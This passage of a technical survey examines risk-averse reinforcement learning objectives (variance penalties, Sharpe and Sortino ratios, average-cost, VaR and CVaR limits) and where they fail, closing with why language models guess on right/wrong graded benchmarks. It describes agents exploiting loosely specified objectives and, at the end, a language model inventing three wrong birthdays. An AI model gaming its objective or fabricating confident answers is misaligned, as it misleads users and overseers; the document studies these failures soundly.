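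The difficulty depends on the size of the rewards. If all rewards are whole numbers between −10 and 10 and an episode has 100 steps, the running total can take at most 2,001 values, so an algorithm can track every combination of state and total. Mannor and Tsitsiklis use this to decide whether zero variance is achievable and to approximate the best trade-off between mean and variance to any desired accuracy, in a time that grows moderately with the size of the rewards. An agent that may randomise needs no more memory than this running total. Restricting the agent to memoryless policies makes the computation harder, because the problem then stays NP-hard even when the rewards are small.

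### Variance of single-step rewards

Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, avoid much of this difficulty by measuring how much single rewards vary. Let J be the average reward per step, with less weight on later steps because of the discount. The single-step variance, which they call reward volatility, is the average squared distance of a reward from J, with the same weights:

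ν² = E[(reward − J)²]

The agent maximises J − λν². Bisi and colleagues prove that

variance of the return ≤ ν² / (1 − γ)²

An agent that makes all its rewards nearly equal therefore makes its return nearly constant, but the return can also be constant when the rewards vary widely. The following table compares three sequences of rewards at γ = 0.99.

| Rewards | Single-step variance | Variance of the return |
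|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 in turn | 1 | 0 |
| +1 or −1, with a new coin toss at each step | 1 | 50 |
| +1 or −1 throughout, with one coin toss at the start | 1 | 10,000 |

The upper bound is 10,000 in all three cases. The last sequence reaches it, so no tighter bound of this kind is possible. In the first sequence, each loss cancels the gain before it and the return never varies. An owner who wants steady totals would choose the first sequence and avoid the last, but the two have the same single-step variance.

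The agent will even accept a loss to avoid fluctuations that cancel out. Suppose it must choose between the alternating rewards of the first sequence and a certain loss of 0.5 at every step. With λ = 1 and no discounting, the alternating rewards score 0 − 1 = −1 and the certain loss scores −0.5. The agent chooses the loss and is down 50 after 100 steps, when it could have broken even.

The proxy also gives the agent a reason to destroy reward, because any part of a single reward that is more than 1/(2λ) above J lowers the score. The agent can do this without memory by trimming each large reward as it arrives.

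Some owners do care about short-term swings. Bisi and colleagues give the example of banks, which monitor the risk of their trading positions every day and can't wait for the year's total. They compare a policy whose rewards alternate between small gains and losses with one whose swings are ten times as large. Neither policy's return varies, so an agent that penalises only the variance of the return will accept the larger swings for any improvement in average return, however slight. A penalty on the variance of single-step rewards can prevent this.

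Per-step variance is also easier to optimise, because squared deviations at single steps add up over an episode just as rewards do. This let Bisi and colleagues adapt a standard learning algorithm that keeps each policy change small enough to guarantee an improvement. In a simulated portfolio problem, a simpler algorithm of theirs reduced the variance of the return about as much as an existing method that targets it directly. That is encouraging for similar investment problems, but it doesn't carry over to tasks where gains and losses regularly cancel, such as running a shop that pays for stock one week and sells it the next.

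### The Sharpe ratio

The Sharpe ratio, a standard measure in finance, divides the mean return by the standard deviation of returns, usually after subtracting what a riskless investment would have earned. It needs no λ, and it stays the same if all amounts double.

In the example with the tip, a courier that keeps x earns a mean of 10 + 0.1x with a standard deviation of 0.3x. The ratio of mean to standard deviation grows without limit as x approaches 0, so a courier that maximizes it hands back almost everything. If the designer first subtracts the 10 that the courier earns regardless, the ratio is 0.1x / 0.3x, or ⅓, for every positive x, and the courier has no reason to keep 90 rather than 1.

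The ratio can also favour strategies that risk severe losses. In *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) worked out which strategy maximises the ratio for a fund manager who can trade options. For a given average return, strategies with a high ratio make modest profits regularly and occasionally lose heavily. The two funds below illustrate the problem.

| | Fund A | Fund B |
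|---|---|---|
| Yearly return | +15% or −5%, equally likely | +5.75% with 99% probability, otherwise −69.25% |
| Mean | 5% | 5% |
| Standard deviation | 10% | 7.5% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Sortino ratio | 1.41 | 0.72 |
| Equally good sure return | 3.6% | 0.5% |

Fund B has the higher Sharpe ratio although it occasionally loses more than two-thirds of its investors' money. Its two possible returns differ by 75 percentage points, but its standard deviation is only about a tenth of that gap, because the gap is multiplied by the square root of 0.01 × 0.99. Fund B also scores higher on the first proxy for any positive λ, because the funds have equal means and fund B has the lower variance.

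The Sortino ratio divides the mean return by a deviation that counts only returns below a target, here zero. Ma, Liu and Xia (2025), in *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, find its rationale convincing because upside volatility is a bonus. The Sortino ratio ranks these two funds sensibly, but Goetzmann and colleagues note that managers can manipulate related ratios as well.

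Ingersoll and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, show that managers can substantially inflate popular measures even when trading is expensive. They also describe a measure that managers can't inflate this way. It resembles an average of a power utility over the history of returns. The last row of the table uses such a utility, −1/W² for a year that multiplies wealth by W, to give the sure return that would be exactly as good as each fund.

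Under a power utility, more money is always better, so the agent has no reason to destroy any. Large losses count heavily even when they are rare. Since the measure is an average over periods, a designer can use each period's utility as the reward. In their betting experiment, Baumann and colleagues similarly rewarded changes in the logarithm of wealth.

### Training agents on the Sharpe ratio

The Sharpe ratio belongs to a whole period and provides no reward for a single trade. Designers of trading agents often use the differential Sharpe ratio instead, which approximates how much the latest return changes the ratio. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (2026) adopts it for this reason. In the version in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026), the reward is

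z − ½ · S · z²

where S is the recent Sharpe ratio and z is the distance of the latest return from the recent average, in standard deviations. This reward peaks at z = 1/S, and beyond that point a larger gain lowers it. For a trader with a daily ratio of 0.1, which corresponds to about 1.6 a year, the peak is at ten standard deviations and hardly matters. With a ratio of 2 per step, it is at half a standard deviation, and the agent would often do better by giving up profit. The study of market impact also subtracts a penalty whenever the portfolio falls further below its earlier peak, so its agents have a separate reason to avoid large losses.

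*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) points out that training on this approximation can produce a policy that does not maximise the exact ratio. Its method optimises the exact ratio over the whole episode and often achieved a better balance of return and risk. However, this does not guard against strategies like fund B's, because their exact ratio is high.

Goetzmann and colleagues' work is theoretical and concerns fund managers. There is less evidence on trained agents, and it is mixed. In *Deep Learning for Options Trading*, Tan, Roberts and Zohren (2024) trained neural networks to maximise the Sharpe ratio by trading straddles, which are pairs of options that pay off when a share price moves far in either direction. The comparison below is between their best network and a strategy of always holding straddles, with both rescaled towards the same volatility.

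| | Best network | Always holding straddles |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio | 1.33 | 0.70 |
| Mean yearly return | 26.6% | 11.2% |
| Share of periods with a profit | 56% | 45% |
| Average profit divided by average loss | 1.21 | 1.38 |
| Downside deviation | 14.4% | 8.8% |
| Largest fall from a peak | 27% | 29% |

The network won more often, but its wins were smaller relative to its losses, and its downside deviation was higher. During the market crash of early 2020, always holding straddles made large gains while the networks briefly lost money. These results fit the pattern of small regular gains and larger losses. But the network's largest fall was slightly smaller than the benchmark's, and its mean return was more than twice as high, so many investors would sensibly prefer it.

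*Decision-focused Sparse Tangent Portfolio Optimization* (2026) found that models trained directly for the Sharpe ratio achieved higher ratios than models trained to predict returns, but their portfolios often fell further from their peaks. By contrast, *A Learnable Wavelet Transformer for Long-Short Equity Trading and Risk-Adjusted Return Optimization* (2026) found that adding the Sharpe ratio to the training objective for share trading both raised the ratio and reduced the largest fall, on average over ten training runs per industry.

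Two other studies differ on whether the ratio makes agents cautious. In *Regret-Optimized Portfolio Enhancement through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Future Looking Rewards* (2025), agents trained on the differential Sharpe ratio avoided the riskiest assets and struggled to beat the benchmark's annual return. In *Risk-averse policies for natural gas futures trading using distributional reinforcement learning* (2025), a reward based on the ratio improved performance but made agents no more risk-averse than a method that ignored volatility did. The second paper suggests that dividing by recent volatility mainly put the rewards on a common scale, which made learning easier.

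Tests on past prices are a poor way to detect crash-prone strategies. Fund B has a 90% chance of getting through a ten-year test without a crash. Without a crash, its measured standard deviation would be 0 and its Sharpe ratio infinite. An agent trained on those ten years would have no data showing that a crash was possible.

Searching through many strategies inflates the ratio further. In *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), a language model proposes trading strategies, and the best ratio on the search data rises as the model tries more of them. The system therefore raises the required ratio after each trial. This corrects for luck but not for errors in the data. A strategy that the researchers deliberately gave access to future prices reached a ratio of 35 and fully passed the statistical corrections.

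An agent trained with a penalty on volatility can also end up doing nothing. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) trained agents to trade three cryptocurrencies with a strong volatility penalty. On two of the three, the agents trained with the REINFORCE algorithm ended up holding nothing, which gives zero volatility and zero profit. Aldridge and colleagues call this a degenerate solution. On one of these two currencies, an agent trained with a different algorithm kept trading under the same reward. If the idle agent had a higher average reward than the trading agent, the penalty was too strong. If it had a lower one, training failed. Each configuration was trained only once, so the result doesn't show how often this happens.

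### What newer algorithms guarantee

Several algorithms published since 2023 have guarantees, but their strength depends on which variance the algorithm controls. Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, control the variance of the total return. Their algorithm includes the running total in the state and alternates between computing the current policy's mean and finding the best policy for that mean. They prove that it reaches a local optimum, a policy that the agent can't improve by occasionally following another one. It reaches the best policy overall only under an extra condition, which the standard multi-period investment problem satisfies. In their experiments, the algorithm found the best policy for investment and for managing a queue, but only local optima for inventory control.

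The older paper *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Xia, 2017) covers an easier special case. It considers only policies that have the same prescribed mean return from every starting state. Minimising variance among these policies becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a new reward and a discount of γ² instead of γ. In many problems, however, few policies have exactly the prescribed mean.

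The guarantees are stronger for single-step variance. *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds the best trade-off between mean and variance over an endless run without discounting, in a finite number of rounds. Ma and colleagues do the same for the Sharpe ratio, with or without discounting. They solve a series of simpler problems, and the ratio rises each time until it reaches its maximum. They believe theirs is the first method based on dynamic programming to guarantee this. Because both methods measure variance step by step, they count fluctuations as risk even when those fluctuations cancel out. A guarantee of finding the optimum also doesn't help when the optimum is bad, as in the example with the tip, where an algorithm that works perfectly still returns 79.

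These methods assume that the designer knows the probabilities in the environment. Panda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, propose algorithms that learn from experience and prove that they converge with probability 1. The proof requires only that the variance estimate stay within fixed bounds, not that it approach the true variance of the return. One version keeps several copies of the agent's value estimates, each of which skips half of the updates at random, and uses the disagreement between copies as the variance estimate. If the updates get smaller over time, as Panda and colleagues assume, the copies eventually agree even when the returns still vary widely, so the penalty disappears.

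The convergence proof therefore does not show that the learned policy has steady returns, and the evidence for that comes from experiments. In a case study of superconductor manufacturing, the version that measures how much the value estimates fluctuate during learning cut the standard deviation of the return by 63%. It also cut the variability of the product's critical current, the most current it can carry while superconducting, by 74%.

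## Limiting the worst outcomes

Variance is the wrong measure for an owner who doesn't mind uneven results and only wants to avoid terrible ones. Designers often use a simpler limit instead, on either the average loss per episode or the probability of a large loss. A limit on the average still allows a few disastrous episodes, and a limit on the probability doesn't restrict how large the rare losses can be. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) accounts for both the frequency and the size of disasters, but it is harder to train on and requires knowing the tail of the loss distribution.

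### A limit on average cost

Besides rewards, the agent now receives costs, such as 1 for every step that a robot spends in a hazardous area. If C is the total cost of an episode and d is the budget, the problem is to

maximise expected return, subject to E[C] ≤ d

The standard formulation in safe reinforcement learning requires a policy's expected cost to stay within a budget, and recent work still uses it. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes an algorithm that keeps a robot safe throughout training with high probability. The proof assumes, among other things, that the designer's initial model of the robot is accurate to within a known bound and that some policy is safe under every model within that bound. But a policy counts as safe if its expected cost is within the budget, so the guarantee doesn't rule out a catastrophic episode.

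Many algorithms enforce the limit with a penalty weight λ that they learn during training. The agent maximises

expected return − λ · (E[C] − d)

λ changes with the agent's results, unlike a collision penalty set by hand. The algorithm raises λ after a batch of episodes whose average cost is above d and lowers it, though never below 0, after a batch whose average cost is below d.

The update depends only on the average cost. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) point out in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* that two policies with the same average cost lead to the same update, even if one has a far worse tail. In their example, the budget is 25, and a policy has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its average cost is 10, so it meets the limit, but the CVaR of its cost at α = 0.1 is 100, four times the budget.

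Because the policy is under budget, λ falls towards 0. If the costly episodes bring in extra reward, the agent then has a reason to make them more frequent or more severe. It could raise the cost of each bad episode from 100 to 250 without exceeding the budget.

The tail can't get any worse than that under this budget. Costs are never negative, so the worst share α of episodes can at most account for the whole average:

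CVaR of cost ≤ E[C] / α

A designer can use this inequality to control the tail by limiting the average cost. Keeping the average at or below 2.5 guarantees that the worst tenth of episodes have an average cost of at most 25. But this limit also forbids a policy with a cost of exactly 20 in every episode, even though the average over its worst tenth is only 20.

*SteinGate* (2026) also objects that an expected-cost limit lets many safe episodes make up for rare catastrophes. It proposes applying a function to each episode's total cost before averaging. For example, if the function is 1 above the budget and 0 below it, the average is the probability of exceeding the budget. A function that rises faster than the cost gives extra weight to severe episodes.

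### The worst episodes of trained agents

Tetteh and Fleming measured how large the tail is in practice. They began with three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. In these three, a robot has to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and has a cost budget of 25. They trained agents with five standard algorithms that limit the average cost, then ran each trained policy for 100 test episodes with new layouts. The CVaR below is the average cost of the ten highest-cost episodes. All figures are averages over the training runs.

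| Task | Algorithm | Runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR of cost, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
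| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

Every tail exceeds the budget, by a factor of 4.4 to 18.2. But eight of the nine rows also break the average limit, so they show that training failed to enforce the objective, not that the objective was wrong. The three high-return agents on PointGoal1 had average costs of about twice the budget. Better training would have lowered those averages and probably the tails too. If TRPO-Lagrangian's tail had shrunk in proportion to its average, it would still have been about 59, more than twice the budget, but the experiment can't show whether the tail would have shrunk by that much.

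Only the CPO row shows a gap in the objective. Its mean cost of 19 meets the limit of 25, but its worst tenth of episodes costs 139 on average, so a designer who looked only at the mean would approve it. The 19 is an average over three runs, so a single run may have exceeded the limit. On PointPush1, a task from a later test, SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a tail of 76. Higher reward doesn't explain these tails, since CPO's return was about a ninth of the best agents' and the return on PointPush1 was zero. The results show that an agent can meet an average limit and still have a bad tail, but they don't show an agent gaining reward from one.

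Tetteh and Fleming then tried stricter methods in 38 training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and 9 on PointButton1:

- In 13 runs, the agent learned to predict violations and gave priority to avoiding them where it expected one.
- In 4 runs, the agent could see how much of its budget was left, and a penalty replaced the reward once it had overspent.
- In 12 runs, the algorithm set λ from an estimate of the tail in the ten latest episodes. When that estimate was the CVaR at α = 0.1, it was simply the cost of the worst of the ten.
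- In 9 runs, the agent predicted the whole distribution of future costs for each action and paid a penalty for the upper tail.

None of these approaches worked. As the penalties grew, the return fell to about zero. Meanwhile, the CVaR stayed above about 130 on PointGoal1, where it often rose, and between 200 and 420 on PointButton1. Among the methods with a penalty weight, only agents with λ close to 0 kept a high return, and their average costs were far over budget.

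Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot needs to go. That could explain why a safe robot would earn less, but not why the tail stayed so bad after the return had collapsed. A robot that parked in a clear spot would also earn about nothing, but it would incur no cost, because the hazards on PointGoal1 don't move. The trained agents did worse than that, which again points to failed training. Each configuration also had only one run.

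The results were better on four locomotion tasks, in which simulated legged robots earn reward for running and incur a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming compared standard algorithms with their own, OQ-SAC, which explores optimistically and applies a fixed penalty to its estimate of the tail cost.

| Task | SAC-Lagrangian: return | Mean cost | CVaR | OQ-SAC: return | Mean cost | CVaR |
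|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,255 | 308 | 597 | 2,868 | 0 | 0 |
| Hopper | 1,164 | 70 | 97 | 877 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Ant | 2,909 | 2.9 | 6.1 | 2,656 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Walker2d | 1,273 | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1,617 | 2.4 | 10.7 |

OQ-SAC kept the tail within the budget of 25 in every run except one of five on Walker2d, where the tail reached 28.3. However, the tail penalty doesn't explain this success. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced it with a penalty on average cost, the tail still stayed within budget in every run on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and Hopper's return rose to 1,246. SAC-Lagrangian also kept the tail within budget on these two tasks when they gave it an average-cost target of 10 or 5 instead of 25, though they tried this with only one training seed.

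This is probably because a robot can run just below the speed limit in every episode. Its average cost is then close to 0, which also limits the tail. On Ant, SAC-Lagrangian's average of 2.9 means its CVaR could not have exceeded 29. A limit on average cost can therefore be enough when the agent can avoid nearly all costs without giving up much reward.

Tetteh and Fleming conclude that agents controlled the tail where they could reliably produce episodes with both low cost and high return. On HalfCheetah, all of OQ-SAC's episodes were within budget and the median return was 2,931. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes combined a safe cost with a high return. Part of the conclusion is true by definition, because a policy can't have a safe tail at α = 0.1 unless at least 90% of its episodes are within budget. Every task with a controllable tail was a locomotion task, so the experiments can't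 separate the effect of the cost structure from other differences between running and navigating.

They also varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, again with one run per setting. With one hazard, 90% of episodes were within budget and the CVaR was 40.9. With two, 94% were within budget, but the CVaR was 116.2. The robot in the two-hazard setting would look safer if we counted only how often episodes went over budget.

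### A limit on the probability of a large loss

A quantile limit, also called a value-at-risk (VaR) limit, caps the probability of losing more than a set amount. Suppose an owner allows at most a 5% chance of losing more than 100, and the agent can choose between a guaranteed gain of 10 and two gambles that each have a 4% chance of going wrong.

| Option | Mean | Chance of losing more than 100 | VaR, α = 0.05 | CVaR, α = 0.05 |
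|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| +60, or −1,000 with probability 0.04 | 17.6 | 4% | 60 | −788 |
| +80, or −1,400 with probability 0.04 | 20.8 | 4% | 80 | −1,104 |

All three options meet the limit, so an agent that maximises expected return takes the gamble that returns +80 or −1,400. The limit does not stop the losses from growing further. The agent wins 24 times as often as it loses, so every extra 1 in the usual gain offsets up to 24 more in the rare loss. Training on VaR itself would not help, because VaR also ranks this gamble first. Luo and Delage (2026) chose CVaR over VaR for this reason in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*.

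CVaR exposes the problem. For the gamble on +60 or −1,000, the worst 5% of episodes consist of the 4% that lose 1,000 and another 1% that win 60:

CVaR = (0.04 × −1,000 + 0.01 × 60) / 0.05 = −788

An owner who instead required a CVaR of at least −100 would rule out putting all the money into either gamble. If the agent could split its money between the sure 10 and the gamble on +60 or −1,000, it could put about 14% into the gamble. The mean outcome would then be about 11, and the agent would never lose more than about 129.

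A quantile limit can also prevent an agent from spreading its risk. Suppose the agent puts half of its money into each of two independent gambles on +60 or −1,000. The mean outcome is still 17.6, and the CVaR improves from −788 to −487 because the agent rarely loses both gambles. But a single loss now leaves it down 470, and the chance of at least one loss is 7.8%, so the limit forbids this safer combination while allowing the agent to put everything into one gamble.

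### How a VaR limit can deepen losses

Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, mention a general form of this objection, that the VaR of a whole portfolio can exceed the sum of the VaRs of its parts. Their main result is that an investor with a VaR limit can lose more in the worst cases than the same investor with no limit.

Their investor is already cautious, maximising the expected value of a concave utility of final wealth. The limit requires wealth to stay above a floor with probability at least 1 − α. The investor can trade continuously in a market that can provide any pattern of payoffs, and so can in effect buy wealth separately for each possible state of the economy. Wealth in the worst states is the most expensive relative to the probability of those states.

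For example, an investor starts with 100 and maximises the expected logarithm of wealth while keeping the probability of finishing below 90 to at most 5%.

| State | Probability | Price of 1 paid in this state | Final wealth, no limit | Final wealth, VaR limit | Final wealth, expected-loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 60% | 0.45 | 133 | 122 | 117 |
| Poor | 35% | 0.45 | 78 | 90 | 90 |
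| Worst | 5% | 0.10 | 50 | 46 | 70 |

To meet the VaR limit, the investor must raise wealth in the poor state from 78 to 90. The worst state has a probability of exactly 5%, so the investor may leave it uninsured. The money for the poor state comes from the other two states. The investor has fewer losses than before, but the largest loss grows because wealth in the worst state falls from 50 to 46.

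Basak and Shapiro prove that this pattern holds in general. The investor keeps wealth exactly at the floor in moderately bad states and leaves the most expensive states, with a total probability of exactly α, uninsured. The set of uninsured states doesn't depend on the investor's taste for risk or starting wealth. They also prove that, for a standard family of utilities and constant market conditions, the expected loss from the large-loss outcomes is at least as great as without the limit.

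To fix this, they propose limiting the expected loss below the floor, valued at market prices. In the example, a limit of 2 on this value leaves the investor with 70 in the worst state. In their numerical cases, losses in the worst states under a VaR limit were 1–10% greater than with no limit, and often two to ten times those under an expected-loss limit. Most of the second difference arises because the expected-loss limit reduces losses, since the VaR limit increases them only slightly.

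The VaR-limited investor can also behave much like a gambler who stakes everything to reach a target. When the market has fallen and it is unclear whether the investor will finish above the floor, the best strategy can be to hold more stock than an investor without a limit would, to try to get back to it.

The effect on a whole market is more favourable. *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices* (Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, 2002) models an economy in which some investors have a VaR limit and their trading moves prices. The limits usually reduce volatility and make severe market losses less likely, but in some cases they make extreme losses more likely, especially when α is high or investors consume a large share of their wealth. These results concern the market's returns, so the investors who have the limit may still suffer larger losses.

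How often a manager checks the limit also matters. In Basak and Shapiro's model, the limit applies only to final wealth. In *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators*, Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020) report Cuoco and colleagues' earlier finding that a continuously applied VaR limit makes a cautious investor take less risk.

In *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019), Armstrong and colleagues consider a harder case, a trader who shares in profits through bonuses but can walk away from losses. They find that a limit on the final result, even a limit on CVaR, does not restrain this trader at all in typical complete markets, including the standard Black–Scholes model of option prices. An agent is in a similar position if its training episodes end at bankruptcy and larger debts do not reduce its reward further.

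The trader can get around a CVaR limit by selling insurance against very rare events. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.1%, and buyers pay 0.03 for each 1 that the trader promises to pay if it happens. Promising 10,000 brings in 300. The event happens in one in 50 of the worst 5% of episodes, so the average payout in those episodes is 200 and the CVaR at α = 0.05 is +100. If the trader sells a hundred times as much, the CVaR rises to +10,000, but the trader loses 970,000 if the event happens. This works whenever the price is more than 1/α times the probability, here 20 times, and the Black–Scholes model includes events rare enough to meet that condition.

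A continuous limit makes this harder. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a risk manager checks the position at every moment, assessing it as if the trader would hold it for a short period. If the limit is strict enough for the quality of the investment, it caps the position's size and reduces the trader's potential gain. The limit can still fail if the trader can trade derivatives, because the trader can keep replacing one short-lived option with another, each of which satisfies the limit.

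A limit on expected utility is more robust. Armstrong and Brigo (2017) show in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* that, in reasonable markets, such a limit restrains these traders even if the utility is only modestly concave. Under a suitable utility of this kind, a loss of 970,000 counts more than a hundred times as much as a loss of 9,700, so a trader who keeps selling insurance eventually breaks the limit.

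### CVaR as the objective

Instead of setting a limit, a designer can train the agent to maximise CVaR. In the example with two gambles, such an agent takes the sure 10. Unlike an agent with a variance penalty, it has no reason to destroy an unexpected gain. Splitting money between two risks never gives a lower CVaR than the weighted average of their separate CVaRs.

However, CVaR ignores differences among the better outcomes. At α = 0.1, the courier that sometimes receives a tip of 90 is indifferent between keeping the tip and throwing it away. Its CVaR is 10 either way, because the worst tenth of deliveries never includes a tip.

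*Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues, 2021) shows that several policies can share the best possible CVaR but differ in average cost. In its example, a journey takes an unlucky turn with probability 0.1 and then costs 10. At α = 0.1, the CVaR is 10 as long as no lucky journey costs more than 10. A leading algorithm still guards against the worst case after a lucky turn, which raises the average cost without improving the CVaR.

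Their remedy is to choose the policy with the lowest average cost among those with the best CVaR. The agent starts cautiously and takes more risks once its actions can no longer affect the tail. In four test problems, including road journeys simulated from real traffic data, this method reduced the average cost while keeping the best CVaR. A weighted sum of CVaR and the average would also break ties, but it can accept a worse CVaR in exchange for a better average.

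CVaR also does not distinguish between tails with the same average. If all other episodes return 0, a 5% chance of losing 100 and a 0.05% chance of losing 10,000 both have a CVaR of −100 at α = 0.05. An owner who could survive the smaller loss but not the larger one needs a smaller α or a utility that penalises large losses more heavily.

Training on CVaR is also inefficient, because only the worst episodes contain information about it. The usual method, a policy gradient, runs a batch of episodes, keeps the worst fraction α and adjusts the policy to improve them. With 400 episodes and α = 0.05, it learns from only 20. A CVaR limit has the same problem, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that only a fraction α of the sampled episodes is useful.

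Discarding the best episodes can prevent the agent from learning at all. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) call this "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. In their maze, the agent loses 1 point per step, up to 32, and earns 16 for reaching the target. The short route passes a spot where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. This route has the higher average return, but a longer route that avoids the guard has the higher CVaR at α = 0.05.

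With the standard CVaR method, the agent never learned the longer route. At times during training, it took that route in up to half of the episodes, but none of those episodes were among the worst 5%, so the algorithm never used them. In most training steps, the worst 5% were all episodes where the agent wandered around without meeting the guard or reaching the target, and they all returned −32. The method weights each episode by how far its return falls below the 5% cutoff. When all the returns in the worst 5% are equal, every weight is 0 and the policy stops changing.

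Greenberg and colleagues prove that an agent is unlikely to escape from this situation by chance. Suppose a share β of its episodes tie for the lowest return, with β greater than α. With N episodes per batch, the probability of escaping within n training steps is at most

n · e^(−2N(β − α)²)

For α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and N = 400, this is less than one in ten million even after a million steps.

Their repair starts training with α = 1, which uses every episode, and lowers α gradually. It also runs more episodes under dangerous conditions, such as a guard who is present more often, and corrects for this when it estimates the CVaR. Both parts were necessary in the maze. Gradually lowering α alone led the agent to take the short route, and when the algorithm only added dangerous conditions, it still ignored successful episodes. The method requires some control over the training conditions, which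 a designer usually has in a simulator but may not have elsewhere.

In a driving game where the agent had to follow an erratic car closely, the standard method for CVaR at α = 0.01 produced a worse CVaR than training on the average return. The repaired method reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the baselines. In a third test, where the agent rented servers to handle user requests, the standard CVaR agent kept eight servers running at all times, while the repaired one normally ran five and added more when demand surged. The standard training method causes these failures, since the repaired method found policies with a better CVaR.

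Researchers have since tried to use all the episodes. *Return Capping* (2025) replaces every return above a cap with the cap. With the right cap, the best policy is the same as for CVaR, and successful episodes still affect training because they score better than failed ones. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) combines an ordinary policy with one that the algorithm adjusts for risk. According to Luo and Delage, the mixture works mainly when cautious and ordinary agents would act alike in most states.

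Luo and Delage themselves add a term that estimates quantiles of the return from all the data. They compared the methods in a maze where the short route passes through a square with a very uncertain reward. Each update used 20 episodes, so at α = 0.1 the standard CVaR method learned from two, and it failed. Return capping earned high returns but didn't find the cautious route in every run, even though the researchers gave it the correct cap. Their own method found it quickly and reliably. It also had the best CVaR in a lunar landing task. But they had designed these tasks so that the cautious behaviour was easy to recognise, and they have not proved that the quantile part of their method converges to the best policy. (Other algorithms can optimise CVaR exactly, at the price of a larger state.)

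A CVaR is only as reliable as the model or data behind it. Rigter and colleagues use a known equivalence that shows how much error in the probabilities a CVaR allows for. At α = 0.05, the CVaR of a return equals the lowest average an adversary could produce by multiplying each outcome's probability by up to 20, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. For the gamble on +60 or −1,000, the adversary raises the probability of losing from 0.04 to 0.8, and the average becomes 0.2 × 60 − 0.8 × 1,000 = −788, as before.

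This gives the owner some protection against underestimated risks. But if the model puts the probability of losing 1,000 at 0.1% instead of 4%, the adversary can raise it only to 2%. The CVaR is then +38.8, and the agent prefers the gamble to the sure 10. A disaster missing from the model has a probability of 0, which stays 0 when multiplied by 20.

Learning from experience doesn't remove the problem. A 0.3% chance of loss is enough to make the sure 10 the better choice by CVaR, yet there is a 74% chance that 100 episodes of the gamble contain no loss. A designer who tests the agent with those episodes would usually measure a CVaR of +60.

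Some algorithms need less data because they assume a shape for the tail. WCSAC, which Tetteh and Fleming also tested, has a version that estimates the mean and variance of future costs and assumes that the costs follow a normal distribution. At α = 0.1, its estimate of the CVaR is the mean plus 1.75 standard deviations. For the policy that costs 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in the other 10, this formula gives about 63, whereas the true CVaR is 100.

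In Tetteh and Fleming's locomotion tests, this version kept the tail cost within budget on HalfCheetah and Ant, but on Hopper the worst tenth of episodes had an average cost of about 180. The normal assumption may not be the only cause of the Hopper result, because they gave WCSAC a penalty weight of 5 on every task and OQ-SAC a weight of 30 on Hopper.

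## Language models: error penalties, average harm and reliability

Developers of language models may also want to limit risk, for example by having a model's answers be right at least 90% of the time or by making seriously harmful responses extremely rare. When a model is asked a single question with a checkable answer, it only has to decide whether to answer or admit that it doesn't know. A simple reward can set how confident the model must be before it answers. Goals that cover many responses have the same problems with averages and tails described earlier.

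### Why models guess

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they checked, nine graded answers strictly as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth might still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

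In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, requesting a date only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

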